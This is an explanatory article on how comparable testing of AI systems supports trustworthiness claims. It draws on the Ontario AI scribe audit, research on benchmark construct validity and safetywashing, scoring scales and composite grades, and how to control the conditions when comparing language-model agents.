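# Comparable evaluation of AI systems and confidence in claims that they are trustworthy

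## What a trustworthiness claim is and why comparable tests are meant to support it

A trustworthiness claim is a statement that an AI system has some property people rely on, such as accuracy, safety, fairness, security or reliability. Developers usually back these claims with test results. Comparable evaluation means testing different systems in the same way, so that differences in the results reflect differences between the systems rather than between the tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traces its own work of this kind to the late 1960s, when it began measuring automated fingerprint identification. Its account of that history, *SI measurement and evaluation*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

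Suppose a clinic wants to buy an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Two vendors each advertise their product as safe and accurate. The first reports 97% accuracy and the second 94%, each on its own test. The first may have used clear speech recorded in a quiet room and counted correct words, while the second may have used noisy consultations and counted notes free of clinical mistakes. Even if both vendors are honest, the clinic cannot tell from these figures which scribe to buy.

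Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested real vendors' AI scribes by having bidders process the same simulated recordings. Its list of approved scribes took effect in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 60% of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. According to a news report on the audit, *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine systems made up patient information and 17 missed key details. The test used only two simulated consultations, far too few to estimate how often any one scribe makes mistakes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also relays a caution that the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025. Still, every vendor worked from the same material, so their results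 can be compared more directly than the claims in the clinic's two brochures.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the vocabulary of testing

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. People can trust a system that is untrustworthy or distrust one that is trustworthy, and the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) built its account of AI assurance on these two possibilities. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), CDEI calls the first "misplaced trust", which exposes people to harm, and the second "unjustified mistrust", which leads people to leave good technology unused. CDEI speaks of justified trust only when trust and trustworthiness coincide.

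CDEI took its model from accounting. An investor cannot inspect a company's books, so an independent auditor examines them against known criteria and publishes a conclusion. Cyber security and quality management later adapted this arrangement. In the AI version, the vendor is responsible for the system, a practitioner gathers evidence about it, and the buyer uses the conclusion. CDEI identifies two problems. The information problem is that organisations need a reliable and consistent way to find out whether a system is trustworthy. The communication problem is that they need to convey the evidence to people at a level those people can use. Comparable testing mainly addresses the information problem, though its advocates often expect it to solve the communication problem too.

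The vocabulary is not fully settled. Official documents use the acronym TEVV for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an international standard, tries to distinguish the four terms. Evaluation, the broadest, is any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures a specified characteristic by a repeatable procedure, such as scoring a scribe on 500 recordings. Verification determines whether the product meets its specifications. Validation determines whether it meets the requirements of a particular use, so it can't be done without knowing that use. A scribe that meets its specifications, and so passes verification, can still fail validation at a clinic where half the consultations are in Portuguese.

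Two more terms matter for comparison. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An evaluation protocol is everything evaluators do to run a test, including choosing the items, wording the prompts (the instructions given to the system), choosing the settings and scoring the results. This definition of a protocol follows *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes with ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. The Network uses "evaluation" for what many others call a benchmark. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the British research programme RAi UK, says that the lack of accepted definitions of trustworthiness itself hampers consistent evaluation.

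### Which properties people make claims about

The most widely used list of properties comes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST is now revising the framework. The questions about scribes in the right-hand column are illustrations.

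| Characteristic | Meaning | A question for the buyer of a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so without failure under given conditions | Does the note name the drug the doctor prescribed? |
| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could a wrong note lead to harmful treatment? |
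| Secure and resilient | Keeps out unauthorised access and withstands unexpected events | Can an outsider reach the recordings? |
| Accountable and transparent | Information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it | Who answers for a mistake? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it produced an output and what the output means | Can the doctor trace a line of the note to something the patient said? |
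| Privacy-enhanced | Safeguards people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Where does the vendor keep the recording? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses harmful bias and discrimination | Are the notes as good for patients with strong accents? |

NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics because it regards validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness. An AI medical scribe that keeps its recordings secure is still not useful if it gets the drugs wrong. Reliability also affects the evidence from other tests, because a safety or fairness test only samples a system's behaviour under stated conditions. If the system behaves differently under the same conditions a week later, the sample supports very little. Validity and reliability are not sufficient, though. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics"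 and considers an accurate but opaque system undesirable too.

Any single comparison can therefore support only a limited claim. A shared accuracy test, for example, can support a claim about a system's accuracy but not the broader claim that the system is trustworthy. NIST notes that each characteristic of trustworthiness needs its own set of measurements, and how to measure it may change with the context.

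### Checking a claim and comparing two claims

*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. In claim validation, the evaluator checks whether the system performs as the developer claims, with the stated limitations. The alternative is to examine the system against criteria independent of the developer's claims, such as how accurately it does its task or whether it discriminates unlawfully.

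Claim validation is attractive because, as NTIA points out, it lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, and US consumer protection law already offers remedies against false commercial claims. In a comment to the agency, the security firm Trail of Bits called for auditors to assess performance against verifiable claims rather than accepted benchmarks.

Validating each vendor's claim is not enough to help the clinic choose, though. An auditor could confirm that one scribe gets 97% of words right and that the other writes 94% of its notes without a clinical mistake, but the clinic could not use these figures to choose between them because they measure different things. A vendor can also pass by claiming very little. To compare the scribes, the clinic needs criteria that neither vendor picked, and each vendor's claim must be restated in those terms. NTIA wants something close to this, with replicable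 methods and results in standardised formats, but accepts that evaluators cannot examine an automated vehicle and a program that scores school tests in the same way.

### From a shared test to confidence

The argument for comparable testing goes roughly as follows. Evaluators give several systems the same test, so people can compare the results. The comparison exposes claims that the systems do not meet, and people then rely on each system as much as is warranted. Each step depends on a nontrivial assumption.

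A shared test gives comparable results only if the evaluators have held the right things equal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that outputs should always be scored the same way for every system, but that whether they should be obtained the same way depends on the purpose. An identical prompt may work well for one model and badly for another, so an evaluator who wants to know the best each can do may have to prompt them differently. Ontario had a more basic problem, because vendors ran the recordings offline and sent in the notes with a signed statement that they were unedited. The Auditor General of Ontario observes that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result, but does not allege that anyone cheated.

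Comparison can expose weak claims only if the test measures the property claimed (researchers call this construct validity) and the makers of weak products take part. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a current programme that gives developers common data, metrics and scoring, with test data they have not seen. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects an embarrassing result can stay away. Someone must also act on the results. The Ontario evaluators noticed the errors, but a scribe could get the drug wrong and lose very little of its score. Note accuracy made up only 4% of a vendor's total score, while a domestic presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

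The last step, from exposed claims to sensible reliance, assumes that results reach the people who need them, and that those people understand them and change their behaviour accordingly. It also assumes external validity, meaning that what held in the test also holds in the consulting room. Whether people's confidence follows test results is an empirical question that careful testing of the systems cannot answer.

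### What developers, deployers and users need

A developer has to decide whether a system is good enough to release, and with what restrictions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites earlier work by Burden and colleagues that distinguishes this purpose from an adopter's. Developers and regulators use evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to judge whether it can do specific tasks in their organisations. The developer knows the model best but, as NIST points out, usually doesn't know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. It can therefore do a lot of verification but little validation.

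A deployer, the organization that puts an AI system to use, knows what the system will be used for but may not know how it works. It has to choose one product for one purpose, so an overall ranking may mislead it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One firm may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the software finds, while another may care most about precision, the share of selected candidates who are strong. The two firms could reasonably buy different products based on the same test results.

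This is the best argument against expecting too much from one shared test, and NIST has moved some way towards accepting it. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) offers a four-stage method by which an organisation designs an assessment around its own objectives. But the more an organisation tailors a test to itself, the harder it is to compare the result with anyone else's. A buyer might use shared results to make a shortlist and its own test to choose from it. Shared testing is also still immature, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

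The user, who works with the system or is served by it, needs to judge when to rely on a particular answer. An average doesn't help much with this. If a scribe gets 19 notes in 20 right, the doctor still has to work out which one is wrong. It would be more useful to know where errors are most common, for instance in drug names or with certain accents. Ontario's doctors had guidelines to review every note, which is sensible advice but leaves them to find the weak spots themselves.

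### More trust and better-placed trust

CDEI's notion of justified trust is a better target for testing than trust alone, because a good test of a bad scribe should make doctors trust it less. Official statements tend to present trust itself as the goal. The Network's guidance opens with the aim "to build trust and support confident adoption". *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the UK's member of the Network, says that people's trust in AI and their uptake of it depend on a shared understanding of what drives the systems' behaviour. Taken literally, such statements would make a test successful whenever people trust AI more after it.

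Suppose half the AI scribes on the market are trustworthy, and a certification test passes 90% of those and 80% of the rest. Out of every 100 scribes, 45 trustworthy and 40 untrustworthy ones pass, so passing raises the probability that a scribe is trustworthy from 50% to only about 53%. If the certificate makes buyers 90% confident in a scribe, it has raised their confidence far more than the test result justifies.

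Something similar seems to have happened in Ontario. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, recall in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) that officials assured physicians that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". Yet 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted no third-party audit report, and Supply Ontario relied mainly on the vendors' own statements about security and privacy. Because all 20 had the same approval, it also didn't help in choosing among them.

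In a more recent case, PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested in August that banks and other regulated companies might treat a voluntary government checkpoint for the most powerful models as a seal of inspection. The White House had announced the day before that its testing framework was final, but it had not published the document or the metrics, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Later that month Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, argued for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Without at least the metrics, a bank that accepted the seal would not know what officials had tested the model for or what counted as a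 pass.

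## Turning a claim into something a test can measure

Suppose a company sells a health chatbot and tells buyers that "the assistant does not give dangerous medical advice". Nobody can test that claim until someone decides what counts as dangerous, which questions to ask the chatbot and how to score its answers. Two evaluators who make these decisions differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same product, and both may describe their results as measures of safety.

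A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure, and its construct validity is how well its scores serve as evidence about that property. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a checklist for people who build benchmarks, and most of the checklist also applies to the medical claim.

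### From "dangerous medical advice" to a score

The evaluator first needs to define a dangerous answer. One option is to call an answer dangerous if a person who followed it would run a clearly higher risk of death or lasting injury than a person who followed current clinical guidance. This definition covers omissions, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain to lie down and rest. It is debatable because it compares the assistant with good medical care. Another evaluator might compare the assistant with what people do without one, such as searching the web or waiting. Both comparisons are defensible, but they support different claims, and the second would pass many answers that the first fails.

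The definition also needs a scope. For example, the test might cover single questions in English from adults, and leave out pregnancy, children and long conversations. Bean and colleagues want designers to state such exclusions, but only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) specify the risks they don't cover. The vendor's claim must not extend to anything the test leaves out.

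"Dangerous advice" includes at least harmful instructions, such as a wrong dose, and missed emergencies. A test has to measure these separately because an assistant can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding the other. An assistant that answers every question with "see a doctor" gives hardly any dangerous advice but is useless, so a sensible test would also include harmless questions and count needless refusals separately.

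*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness of this kind in R-Judge, a published benchmark. R-Judge consists of records of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), and the model under test labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that the model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that labels everything unsafe catches every unsafe record, and the share of its labels that are right is π, the fraction of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested in the paper, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The program would score only 0.5 if the metric were the average of the success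 rates on safe and unsafe records.

Bean and colleagues recommend choosing questions by mapping out the possible items and sampling from them. Here that could mean grouping complaints by urgency and type of patient, then drawing questions from every group and rewording some of them. A medical licensing exam would be easier to use because it comes with vetted answers, but its questions supply the relevant facts in clinical language, while a worried person may forget to mention the blood thinner they take. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) relay the same criticism of bar exams, since a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions.

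Scoring involves another trade-off. Software can mark multiple-choice answers against a key. Free-text answers are closer to real use, but they need to be marked by clinicians, or by a second language model whose verdicts have been checked against clinicians'. Pass/fail scoring also ignores severity, treating an answer that could kill someone the same as one that would cause a rash. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which classifies 40 benchmarks, also notes that severity-weighted scoring is rare.

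The frequency of harmful prompts also matters. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test prompts in two categories, 97.8% of those about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. But the hateful prompts were almost three times as common in a collection of real chats, so the model would fail to refuse an estimated 7 of them per 100,000 queries, against 1 about self-harm. This assumes that the model refuses real prompts as often as test prompts. The estimate also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could easily do more harm than seven bad answers to hateful prompts.

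Finally, the evaluator has to justify the link between the score and the property. One way is to read the wrong answers and find out what caused them. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs very accurately but had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. That drop matters because the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a drain yet.

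### How often benchmarks fall short

Bean and colleagues examined how well published benchmarks handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. One expert coded each paper with a questionnaire on its definitions, tasks, metrics and claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into simpler categories.

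Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 22% didn't define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases all the items came from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

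These figures are rough. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524, where 1 would be perfect. The review also misses benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference. Some of the failures it counts are hard to avoid, because any definition of a concept like harmlessness will be contested. But nearly half of the papers give no argument that their benchmark measures what its name suggests, which is hard to excuse.

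Bean and colleagues also applied their checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on school maths, but found it much less clear whether it is evidence of "logical reasoning". A test's validity therefore depends on what its score is used to claim. Similarly, a high mark in a medical exam is decent evidence that an assistant knows medicine, but weak evidence that it will notice an emergency in a rambling message from a frightened user.

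Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, starting from well-known critiques and following citations. Because they collected only critiques, their review shows the range of problems but not how common they are. In one of the studies, Blodgett and colleagues examined four fairness benchmarks and found that all four specified terms such as "stereotype" badly. In another, Blagec and colleagues asked what clinicians want from AI and found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians requested most urgently.

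Eriksson and colleagues also report a more radical objection that concepts like fairness are so contested and unstable that any benchmark for them creates a false sense of certainty. That seems too strong. A score based on an explicit definition is still useful to people who accept that definition, and others can at least see what they disagree with.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capabilities, so a developer can train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. The paper calls this practice "safetywashing".

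To test the idea, they first needed a single number for each model's capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and put them in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Then they computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. PC₁ accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models.

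Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In the selection below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Property it is supposed to capture | Correlation with capability |
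|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
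| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had a mean correlation of about 0.68, so by that standard TruthfulQA behaves like another ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and training compute. How closely a benchmark tracked capability could depend on the choice of metric. For example, calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy in language models, while root mean square calibration error correlated at only 0.20. They differ because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

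A high correlation between safety scores and general capability matters a great deal for judging a developer's claim that its safety work succeeded, but much less for a buyer choosing between two finished assistants. If a larger model knows more drug interactions and therefore recommends fewer lethal combinations, its users really are safer. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but they argue that safety research should add something that bigger models wouldn't have brought anyway. Eriksson and colleagues raise the objection that safety and capability are entwined in any case, since a more capable model can also do more harm. They also repeat the warning that serious biases and safety problems may persist while general ability improves.

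A correlation across models also has limits. Two distinct properties will rise together if the companies that spend most on one also spend most on the other. Ren and colleagues themselves point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They asked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models alike, and whether benchmarks with different labels rank them differently. Ability tests ranked models similarly almost regardless of label, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" were hard to tell apart. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even under the same label. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than among themselves, though the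 correlations with ability tests were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

This supports part of the safetywashing charge. The clearest case is BBQ's accuracy score, which tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. One BBQ item says that two people, one of them a man, often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Ren and colleagues had already found that scores on BBQ's unambiguous questions correlated with capability at 0.77, against −0.37 for the ambiguous ones, so what a BBQ score measures depends on which questions it covers.

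Desai and colleagues also found that the format of a test, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a language model, was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the concept they were labelled as measuring. Because a concept like bias may have several unrelated dimensions, they don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, but a buyer still can't treat two "bias" scores as interchangeable.

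The same goes for agents. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm but last in recognising the safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that fails through incompetence looks as safe as one that refuses. This may explain part of the result, and would be safetywashing in reverse. The link with capability also depended on the metric. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of academic knowledge, while the success rate on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16.

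### Whether ten points always mean the same

Even a valid score can mislead people about the size of a difference. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished types of scale in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as with length.

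The type of a benchmark score depends on what it is supposed to represent. Suppose the medical assistant improves from 40% safe answers to 50%, and a rival improves from 90% to 100%. The two gains are equal as counts, since users get 100 fewer dangerous answers in every 1,000 from each assistant, provided that the test questions resemble real ones. The relative gains are very different, because the first assistant still gives five sixths as many dangerous answers as before and the rival gives none.

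The percentage is even less reliable as a measure of underlying ability. Simple models from psychometrics, including one that Desai and colleagues use, relate ability to the odds of a right answer. On items of equal difficulty, going from 40% to 50% multiplies those odds by 1.5, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11. Real tests mix easy and hard items, so the last few points may also depend on a handful of very hard questions or on errors in the answer key. Without a model of this kind that fits the data, it is safest to treat the score as an ordinal measure of ability. Scores measure harm in the world even less directly. Yu and colleagues observe that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

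### Several properties in one grade

Buyers like a single grade, and averaging is the obvious way to get one. Take two medical assistants with these invented scores:

| | Accuracy | Security | Fairness | Equal weights | Accuracy counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95 | 60 | 85 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| Assistant B | 80 | 85 | 78 | 81.0 | 80.8 |

B scores higher with equal weights, but A scores higher if accuracy counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Any set of weights, including equal ones, expresses how much security somebody would give up for accuracy, so further testing can't settle which set is right. An average also lets a strength offset a weakness, so A's good diagnoses make up for leaked patient records. A hospital with a legal duty to protect those records would do better to set a minimum for security and compare only the products that meet it.

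The spread of scores on each test also affects how much that test counts, though less visibly than the official weights do. If every assistant scores between 90 and 92 on fairness but anywhere from 40 to 95 on security, the security scores will determine nearly all the rankings, whatever the official weights. Evaluators can rescale each test to the same variance, as Ren and colleagues did, but a product's grade then depends on which other products are in the comparison.

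Composites can still be useful. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate. Bean and colleagues accept combining several measures of one concept when no single measure is adequate, but they recommend measuring the components separately. Publishing the component scores and their weights lets a buyer who disagrees with the weights calculate a different total.

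### Measurement theory and human yardsticks

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that the results of AI evaluations can't be properly compared, and calls for a formal theory of measurement that would draw on physical metrology, psychometrics and mathematics. One ingredient is the representational theory of measurement, which treats measuring as mapping relations in the world, such as "system A is at least as capable as system B", to relations between numbers, such as "greater than or equal to". The mapping makes sense only if certain conditions hold. For example, if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

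This makes it hard to give each medical assistant a single safety number. If A is better on doses and B is better on emergencies, neither is "at least as safe" as the other until somebody decides how much weight to give each skill. Perrier's paper outlines a research programme and doesn't yet supply a scale that an evaluator could use.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose scales with humanity as the reference. A task's level is L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it and B is a base that they estimate for each ability. With B = 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2. Scores from different tests would then share a unit, and "human level" would no longer depend on which group of people, such as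 graduate students, took the test.

The difficulty is finding p. Romero and colleagues start from human results on school assessments and cognitive tests, and prompt a language model to estimate how the whole world would do, taking account of age, schooling, forgetting and language. To check the method, they predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for the best version. But they can't check the final step this way, because no sample of the whole world exists.

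They also describe their levels as a ratio scale, the kind of claim that Perrier's programme would examine. Level 4 is twice level 2 because as many people could solve both of two independent level-2 tasks as could solve one level-4 task. In practice the tasks are unlikely to be independent, because people who can solve one hard problem can often solve another.

For the medical claim, a human-referenced scale could express how hard a diagnosis is, but it would measure danger poorly. Almost everyone knows not to double a dose of sleeping pills, so the task would be very low on the scale, yet failing it could be fatal.

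### How far open-weight models lag

The choice of construct can also change the answer to a question that sounds purely factual, such as how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which the proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, at the research institute Epoch AI) used an index of cybersecurity ability and found a lag of 6–7 months, about twice as long. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the same figure on 23 October.

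Expressing the gap in time avoids the problem of scales, because nobody has to know what the 31 points between Kimi and the leading proprietary model mean. An ordinal scale is enough to find the date when a proprietary model first matched Kimi's score. Oddly, though, Kimi's lag grew from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days by 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed.

The two estimates differ in more than the construct. Barry's leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October. It is fairer to compare estimates from the same institute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months on Epoch's general index, still well short of six to seven. But this compares an average over time with a gap at one moment, so it is hard to say how much of the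 difference comes from the construct alone.

A company that wants a general office assistant could reasonably use the general index. A government that wants to know how soon hackers will be able to download today's best attack tools needs the cybersecurity figure, and the general index would badly mislead it. Neither index separately measures how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, so a clinic considering an open-weight assistant would need another test.

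## Deciding what is compared and holding the rest equal

Once evaluators have chosen a property and a way to score it, they must decide what to score. Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent to process referral letters by finding each patient's record, booking an appointment and flagging anything urgent. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way of working. If one agent handles more letters correctly than another, it may have a better model or a better scaffold. It may also have had an easier test, for example because the booking system was down less often.

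In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the term "candidate boundary" for the line between what is being compared and the conditions of the test. A "condition policy" states how evaluators handle everything outside that line, which they can hold equal or deliberately vary in ways they have announced in advance. Any other difference that affects the scores is a confound, because it could explain the result just as well as the candidates could.

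On this account, two scores are directly comparable only if the evaluations were meant to answer the same question (the paper's term is "evaluation target"), the evaluators used the same rule to decide what counts as part of the candidate, and the test conditions were compatible. A shared benchmark name doesn't guarantee any of these. Compatible conditions don't always have to be identical. Evaluators can fairly compare complete agents that have different memory systems, because each maker chose the memory system as part of the product, but the same difference would invalidate a comparison between models.

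The paper argues a position, reports no experiments of its own, and leaves aside other requirements, such as construct validity. Its distinctions are useful mainly because the same two numbers can support very different conclusions.

### Three meanings of a four-point gap

Zhu and colleagues imagine two language models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold with the same settings, the four-point gap reflects a difference between the models, but only in that scaffold. The first model might still score lower than the second in another scaffold.

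If each maker supplied its own scaffold, the four points reflect the agent as a whole. The winner may have the better model, or it may have a worse one and a clever memory system that more than makes up for it. The paper compares this with Formula 1, where a lap time reflects the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy, so nobody can credit a fast lap to the engine alone. The difference may not matter to the clinic, which would buy the whole agent, but it would matter a great deal to an IT supplier that already has a scaffold and only needs a model.

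The two scores could also come from one agent that evaluators tested twice, say 62 with a saved copy of some web pages and 58 on the live web. The gap then measures robustness, or how well performance holds up when conditions change, not how the agent compares with a rival. What counts as a change of conditions depends on the candidate boundary. Rewording the prompt tests a model's robustness because the prompt is outside the model, but it creates a different candidate if the candidate is a complete agent that includes the prompt.

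These results can favor different models without contradicting each other. One model may score highest in the shared scaffold, another may be part of the strongest complete agent, and a third may lose the least performance when conditions change. Zhu and colleagues therefore want separate rankings for models and agents, and would report robustness within each. This also addresses the worry that requiring a shared scaffold would discourage people from inventing better ones, since a better scaffold would still count in the agent ranking.

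### What a comparison of models has to hold equal

Comparing models requires the most control, because nearly everything around a model can affect its score. Besides the scoring, evaluators have to match at least the following:

| Condition | How a difference could distort the comparison |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One scaffold provides worked examples and tells the model to make a new plan after a failure, while another only prescribes the output format |
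| Settings | One model reasons at high effort and the other at low effort |
| Memory | When the history gets too long, one scaffold drops the oldest messages and another summarises them |
| Tools | One model gets a fuller description of the booking tool |
| Parsing | One program accepts a slightly malformed tool call that another rejects |
| Retries | One scaffold lets the model repair a failed call, while another counts it as a failure |
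| Environment | Search results change between the first model's run and the second's |
| Budget | One model gets more time, tokens or attempts |

Test conditions can match even when the models receive different text. In OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls, a tool's description must mark every field as required and allow an empty value for the optional ones. Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual format for such descriptions. An evaluator who wants to give two models the same booking tool may therefore have to describe it in two ways. Zhu and colleagues accept conditions that match in meaning, provided the evaluator fixes and discloses the translation rules.

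Some failures occur before the model runs. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, can block a request to an OpenAI model under its own content policy. If it blocked a referral letter because the letter mentioned an overdose, a test based only on final answers would count the block as the model's mistake. Evaluators can avoid this by logging blocked requests separately.

Evaluators may not be testing quite the same system each time, even when they use the same model. Identical weights and inputs can produce different outputs in different inference engines, the programs that run a model. In a long task, a small early difference can change the next tool call and everything after it. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, partly because of how providers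 batch requests. Providers may also serve the same model with less precise weights, or limit how much text it can take in at once. The Network asks evaluators to record the provider, try a few items first, and investigate if the results are far from the developer's own.

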